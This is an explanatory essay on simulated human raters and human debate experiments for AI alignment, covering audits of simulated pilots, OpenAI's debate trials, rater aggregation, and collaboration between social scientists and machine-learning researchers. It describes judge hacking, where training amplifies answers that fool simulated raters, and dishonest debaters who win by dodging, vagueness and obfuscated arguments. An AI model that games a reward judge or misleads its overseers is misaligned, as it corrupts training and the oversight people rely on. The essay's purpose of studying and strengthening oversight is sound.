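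The 48 configurations combine three models from different companies, two persona formats, two temperatures, two wordings of the instructions, and two ways of showing the pairs (singly or ten at a time). The order of the answers is random in every configuration. The developer also asks each model to guess what the study is testing, because a model that recognises a study of overconfidence may reproduce the textbook result.

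Suppose wrong picks become less common in 41 of the 48 configurations. The median change is a fall of 14 percentage points, and the results range from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 30. The instruction has passed, so the developer randomly assigns 720 people to the old or new version and shows each person one pair. This gives about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong picks from 40% to 30%.

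If wrong picks fall from 40% to 31% in the human trial, the estimated effect on raters is 9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 16. The simulated median of 14 lies within this interval, so the trial cannot show whether the simulation overstates the effect. The developer reports the human result as the finding and also publishes the registration, all 48 simulated results, the prompts, model versions, dates, settings and refusals. If the pilot had failed, the developer would still publish it so that nobody else had to repeat the search.

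### When a system will train against the judge

If the developer then uses the simulated raters to train a chatbot, stricter rules are needed, because training rewards whatever the raters overvalue, as experiments on judge hacking have shown. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that fools the simulated raters. A random check of 200 answers would miss the phrase 82% of the time. In a training run with 100,000 answers, it would appear about 100 times even at its original rate, and each reward would make it more common.

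A good average match with people is therefore too weak a test. Before training, the developer should have people and other models search for answers that the simulated raters wrongly favour. People should rate random samples throughout training, as with simulated debate judges. The developer should decide in advance how far the simulated ratings may drift from the human ones before training stops. The human ratings must stay out of the training data, or they won't be an independent check. The developer should also keep the judge's version fixed, since an unannounced update would change the reward partway through training. Where people can be fooled too, the final test needs answers that someone has verified.

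### The cost of strict rules

Rules like these could slow harmless work, such as using a simulation to find a confusing question. Small laboratories may also not be able to afford a full audit. Ye and colleagues reply that requirements should rise with the strength of the claim, the complexity of the simulation and the stakes. An exploratory study would only need to show that its result does not depend on a single prompt, random run or model. Taillandier and colleagues also ask that the resulting hypothesis be one that real data could disprove. Even Schröder and colleagues, who tell psychologists not to use language models as participants, accept them for pilot testing.

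Cummins has a more basic doubt, similar to the one about calibration, that researchers might do better to put the effort into collecting human data. That may be true for the single instruction above. The 48 configurations require 19,200 simulated ratings, which would cost $192 at one cent each, and the human trial would cost about $3,240 at $4.50 a person. A developer with one idea could go straight to the trial and lose little. Testing 30 candidate instructions on people would take 31 groups of 360 and cost about $50,000, while simulating them would cost about $3,000. In that case the pilot is worth auditing, provided it selects good candidates more often than chance would.

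A weakness of graded rules is that claims tend to get stronger as people reuse results. A manager may later cite a pilot as proof that an instruction works, or a developer may use its simulated raters as a training signal. Studies should therefore state the level of claim in the registration and next to the result, and anyone making a stronger claim should first do the checks it requires.

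## How social scientists and machine-learning researchers can work together

Building a simulated rater and checking it against people takes a combination of skills that few research groups have. Machine-learning researchers can train the simulated rater and see what a chatbot learns from it. Social scientists know how to word a question, recruit a suitable sample and tell a real effect from one caused by the way the study was run. In 2019, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then both at OpenAI, argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that alignment research would need both kinds of researcher.

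Their reason was that methods for learning values from people depend on untested claims about human judgement. Debate, for instance, depends on the argument that a human judge finds most convincing leading to a true and useful answer. Irving and Askell expected debate to amplify the judge's strengths and weaknesses. A judge who drops a bias once someone points it out could reach better answers than they would alone, but one who welcomes misleading evidence for what they already believe would reward debaters for supplying more of it. Debate might therefore work only with judges above some threshold of ability. They called this only an intuition, and thought the threshold might differ widely between questions.

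Irving and Askell proposed having people play the debaters. They adapted the "Wizard of Oz" technique from human-computer interaction research, in which a hidden person operates a system that seems automatic. The debate experiments would not need to hide the people or use machine learning, so a psychologist could run one without waiting for AI systems that can debate.

Designing a good debate experiment is difficult. The experimenter has to know the right answer, and the judge has to find the wrong one plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge, but the judge must be able to check some facts. In one prototype, two debaters looked at a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge could not see. One told the truth and the other lied, and at the end each could reveal a single pixel. In informal play, the honest debater usually won by narrowing the disagreement to smaller and smaller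 parts of the picture. But the judge could also identify the liar by giving both debaters 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. This works because human liars struggle to invent details quickly, but an AI system might not. Irving and Askell wanted experienced experimenters to catch such design flaws.

### What OpenAI's human debates found

A team at OpenAI took up the proposal in the second half of 2019. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates about short physics puzzles. One puzzle was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the bubble weighs almost nothing. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a wrong one.

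The team first planned to show written debates to online workers and compare their accuracy with that of people who had read a single explanation. The workers rushed, so the team switched to more capable judges who could question the debaters. The debates were still unreliable, even when very motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The team then set a much higher target of judges picking the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Beating a baseline by a few points can be a respectable result in psychology, but it would be a weak safeguard in training, where an AI system can learn to exploit the remaining errors.

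Dishonest debaters won by dodging questions, pretending to misunderstand them and steering the discussion away from their weak points. The team responded by making both sides break their arguments into short claims and deciding the debate on one disputed claim. But a debater limited to 250 characters could write something vague and later claim whichever meaning was convenient. The team then added cross-examination, in which the opponent questions separate copies of the debater about what an earlier statement meant. A dishonest debater has to settle the details early or risk giving inconsistent answers. AI systems are easy to copy, but people can only approximate this, for example by playing in teams of two.

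The team also proposed a remedy from the study of forecasting: a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score to a debater who reports the true probability. Suppose an event has a 98% chance of happening, and the honest debater says so while the liar claims 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the higher probability to what happened, the liar wins 98% of the time. One proper scoring rule instead scores each debater by the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. The liar then gains 0.02 points on the honest debater when the event happens and loses 5.3 when it does not, so the liar scores lower on average.

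The team found no remedy for one further problem, which Barnes and Christiano call obfuscated arguments in *Debate update* (2020). They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a published number that mathematicians know is not prime, although nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can pick some value X, then claim that no prime below X divides it and that no larger prime does either, apart from the number itself. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater would have to factor the number to know which. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, but they could construct similar arguments for all their physics questions. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one hidden flaw, a judge who checks 50 steps at random has only a 5% chance of finding it. An honest argument can be just as long, and in both cases the judge hears one debater say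 that a flaw is unlikely and the other say that there must be one somewhere.

These were informal trials among staff and contractors, and the two write-ups describe failures without giving success rates. One dishonest strategy that reliably wins is enough to show that a set of rules can fail, but showing that rules work would take far more debates. It is less clear how much we can learn from the failures about AI debaters, which might find flaws that people miss. Barnes and Christiano thought that machine-learning experiments or theory would suit the next stage better than human experiments.

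### Why people still play the AI's part

Language models now write the arguments in most debate experiments, and people mainly serve as judges. Irving and Askell had expected the two lines of research to merge in this way. People are still useful as debaters when a procedure is new. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) proposes human trials of prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to avoid obfuscated arguments under certain conditions. According to AISI's agenda, nobody had tested this procedure empirically. AISI also wants to know whether small changes to a procedure's inputs produce very different verdicts, and whether cross-examination helps in a careful human experiment, since Michael and colleagues did not use it in theirs.

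Human debaters may also be better at exposing loopholes. A person told to win by any means can quickly invent a trick, whereas a model trained to be honest may not lie as well as it could. An experiment with such a model could make debate look safer than it is. Irving and Askell had the same worry about human debaters who were bad at lying, and they recommended giving debaters practice before measuring the judges' accuracy.

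### How to get better judgements from raters

Most of AISI's cognitive science agenda concerns how developers should collect and combine judgements from human raters who have limited attention, biases and less expertise than the AI system. Psychologists and economists can contribute because they have studied many versions of this question.

Suppose three raters judge independently which of two answers is correct. One is right 90% of the time and the others are each right 60% of the time. A majority vote is correct if all three are right, or if any two are:

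0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 + 2 × (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.792

The vote is right 79.2% of the time, so the developer would do better to ask only the best rater. The most accurate way to combine such votes, when either answer is equally likely to be correct beforehand, is to weight each by the log-odds of the rater's accuracy p:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

The best rater's vote has a weight of 2.20, and the others have weights of 0.41 each. The weaker raters cannot outvote the best one even together, so the weighted verdict is right 90% of the time. If there were six weaker raters, each with an accuracy of 60%, they would overrule the best one if they all voted against it.

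This works only if the developer knows how accurate each rater is. If a mistake in the records gave the largest weight to one of the weaker raters, the verdict would be right only 60% of the time, much worse than a majority vote. Such mistakes are easy to make with a short test. Out of 100 raters who are right 60% of the time, about five will get at least nine out of ten test questions right by luck, but almost none will get at least 45 out of 50. The developer can test accuracy only on questions with known answers, and would have to assume that raters who do well on those also do well on the rest. Irving and Askell list this assumption as one that social scientists should test.

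Raters' own confidence might fill the gap. AISI suggests giving less weight to choices that a rater was unsure of, and to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. It cites Bahrami and colleagues (2010), who had pairs of people judge faint images and discuss their disagreements. Pairs with similar abilities did better than the better member alone, but pairs with very different abilities did worse. People seem to share confidence as if it meant the same thing for everyone, which would be a problem in a group like the three raters above.

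The evidence on discussion is also mixed. Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked a large crowd to estimate quantities and then had some of them agree on answers in small groups. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. Discussion did not help the people who judged debates in Carro and colleagues' study. This could be because a group can average its members' estimates of a quantity but has to choose one answer when there are only two. Researchers would need to test discussion on actual rating tasks to find out which result applies.

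Raters who take more time produce fewer ratings. Suppose people are right 70% of the time after one minute and 80% after four. Four quick raters take as much total time as one slow rater, and if their errors are independent, their majority verdict is right 78.4% of the time, with ties broken at random. That is almost as good as the slow rater. But if the same confident tone misleads all the quick raters, one slow rater is better. AISI notes that people should ideally decide quickly when a choice is very easy or very hard, because extra thought changes little in either case, and asks whether they do this when judging AI outputs.

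Raters can also get help from an AI system, but they may ignore it or trust it too much. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) studied this by asking people to rate the accuracy of sentences written by an AI system, and their own confidence. Some also saw the work of an AI fact-checking assistant, after a warning about its limitations. The assistant made people more accurate, but they relied on it too heavily when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when they saw only search results and evidence. Combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence was also more accurate than using either alone. An experiment like this could keep a developer from making the mistake of giving raters as much help as possible.

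Funding for such work has grown, but only some of it goes to research on people. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026) announced the first grants from the Alignment Project, an international fund with £27 million. The fund had received more than 800 applications, and the successful ones include projects in economics and cognitive science. The announcement describes three projects, none of which is a study of human raters. In the one from social science, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris will use theories of incentives and information to study how AI systems adapt to users' preferences and what the systems should remember. The grants date from February 2026, so most results are probably still some way off. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* mentioned a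 second round, but the institute's website for the fund, *The Alignment Project*, now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

### Finding theories of behaviour with machine learning

Machine learning can help social scientists in return by searching through far more theories than a person could propose and test. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson et al., 2021) applies machine learning to choices between gambles, such as $10 for certain or a 50% chance of $25. Psychologists had usually tested theories of such choices on small sets of problems, but Peterson and colleagues collected choices on almost 10,000 problems.

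Peterson and colleagues wrote existing theories of how people choose between gambles as programs with a part left blank, such as the curve that relates an amount of money to its value for the person, or a stated probability to its influence on the choice. A learning algorithm then filled in the blank from the data. Some of the resulting curves resembled those that psychologists had proposed decades earlier. But a more flexible program, in which the value of one gamble could depend on the alternative, predicted choices better than any theory that values each gamble separately, which showed that the older theories had missed something. The researchers then looked for a readable theory that captured it, and arrived at one in which people switch between different ways of valuing money and weighing probabilities, depending on the problem.

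Large datasets can have their own peculiarities. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas and colleagues, 2024) compared these online choices with choices made in a laboratory. Even when one gamble was plainly better, the online participants' choices were closer to an even split, which suggests they chose more carelessly. A model trained on the online data would learn this carelessness as if it were part of how people value gambles. In terms of the Boltzmann choice rule, its rationality parameter would be too low for attentive people. Finding the problem required both machine learning and a theory of what sensible choices look like.

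Zhu and colleagues (2025) have since applied the same approach beyond gambles. They analysed more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 two-player games and found that people's ability to choose well and to anticipate the other player depends on how complex the game is. If this also holds for raters, a developer should expect their error rate to vary with the difficulty of the material.

*Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science* (Hofman et al., 2021) gives a more general argument for joining the fields. Social scientists usually try to explain behaviour by estimating the effects of particular causes, and seldom check how well their explanations predict new cases. Machine-learning researchers usually judge a model by its predictions, often on data much like its training data. Hofman and colleagues want more studies that combine these approaches by using an explanation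 to predict what will happen when circumstances change.

To find out whether raters who pick longer answers like detail or mistake length for effort, a developer could halve the time allowed for each rating. If raters mistake length for effort because they lack time to check the content, their preference for long answers should become stronger. If they like detail, their preference should stay the same or weaken, because they have less time to enjoy the detail.

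### Which social scientists, and on whose schedule?

Irving and Askell asked for help from many disciplines, including political science and law, but the work they described was experimental. Sloane and Moss (2019) argue in *AI's social sciences deficit* that engineers need ideas and expertise from a much wider range of social science, including fields that use qualitative methods such as interviews and observation.

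Which social scientists to work with depends partly on what the researcher already knows. An experiment can measure whether a new instruction reduces errors, but somebody first has to suspect that the old one causes them. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that raters understand "helpful" in different ways, which an interviewer could discover quickly. Watching raters at work could show that they skim because of how they are paid, a problem that rewording the instructions wouldn't fix. Qualitative researchers may also question the task itself, for example by asking why certain people do the rating and whether those affected by a chatbot would call the same answers errors. Irving and Askell mostly set such questions aside by considering alignment with one person's values, because they thought this was hard enough. A developer who wants to know whether raters can spot a false claim can probably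 manage with a few good experimentalists, but one who wants to know what a chatbot should say about religion or grief needs a wider group that includes qualitative researchers.

The fields also work at different speeds. By the time *Nature* published the study of GPT-4's predictions, two years after the working paper, developers had moved on to much newer models. A machine-learning researcher might see little point in waiting that long, but the delay does less harm to findings about people. Irving and Askell answered the worry that algorithms would change by saying that humans would not. That is a little too strong, since people's trust in AI systems and their skill at spotting AI tricks can change with experience. Their argument is still a good reason to publish the human data separately, so that others can compare them with each new model.

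Credit is harder to share. A machine-learning team that hoped to publish a new method may be disappointed to find that a procedure does not help human judges, although Irving and Askell would value that result because it leaves more time to try something else. A psychologist may gain little from collecting thousands of ratings for someone else's reward model if the work tests no theory. Both have more reason to take part if they agree before the study on a question that matters to each field and on who will publish what.

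### Dividing the work

A shared dataset of human judgements would be a practical start. Suppose social scientists recruit 500 people to rate the same 40 pairs of answers, and the correct answer is known for 20 of the pairs. They record each person's choice, confidence and response time, along with the order in which the answers appeared, and obtain consent for other researchers to reuse the data. Machine-learning researchers can then compare different ways to combine the 20,000 ratings without recruiting anyone else. To weight raters by accuracy, they should estimate each rater's accuracy on some of the pairs with known answers and test the weights on the rest of those pairs.

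Social scientists can also provide the unpublished experiments needed to test newer models. Laboratories could deposit finished studies with an independent archive, which would run each simulation on its own computers and publish the human results only after recording the predictions. Each study could serve as a clean test only until it was published, so the archive would need a steady supply of new ones. The arrangement would suit laboratories that already wait a year or more for a journal's decision.

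Some studies need social scientists and machine-learning researchers to work together from the beginning. In *To Mask or to Mirror* (2025), 748 people worked in 187 groups on a survival exercise and evaluated one another, with their identities either visible or hidden behind aliases. The researchers then gave language models the same personas and had them make the same evaluations. Each model read the transcript of the human group it was matched with, so that a difference in the evaluations could not come from a different conversation. The researchers did not have the models hold their own discussions, because in early trials these went in directions that the human discussions never took. They could compare the evaluations this way only because they had planned the human and simulated parts together and kept the full transcripts.

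Before starting a simulation, a team needs to budget for testing its findings with people. If a new way of assisting raters raises their accuracy from 70% to 75% in simulation, a human study needs about 1,250 independent judgements in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. A team that simulates 30 forms of assistance could reserve enough money to test the five with the best simulated results and five drawn at random from the other 25. The machine-learning researchers would run the simulations and record their predictions, and the social scientists would run the human trials without knowing which forms had done best in simulation. If the random five did as well as the top five, the team would have no reason to pay for the simulation next time.
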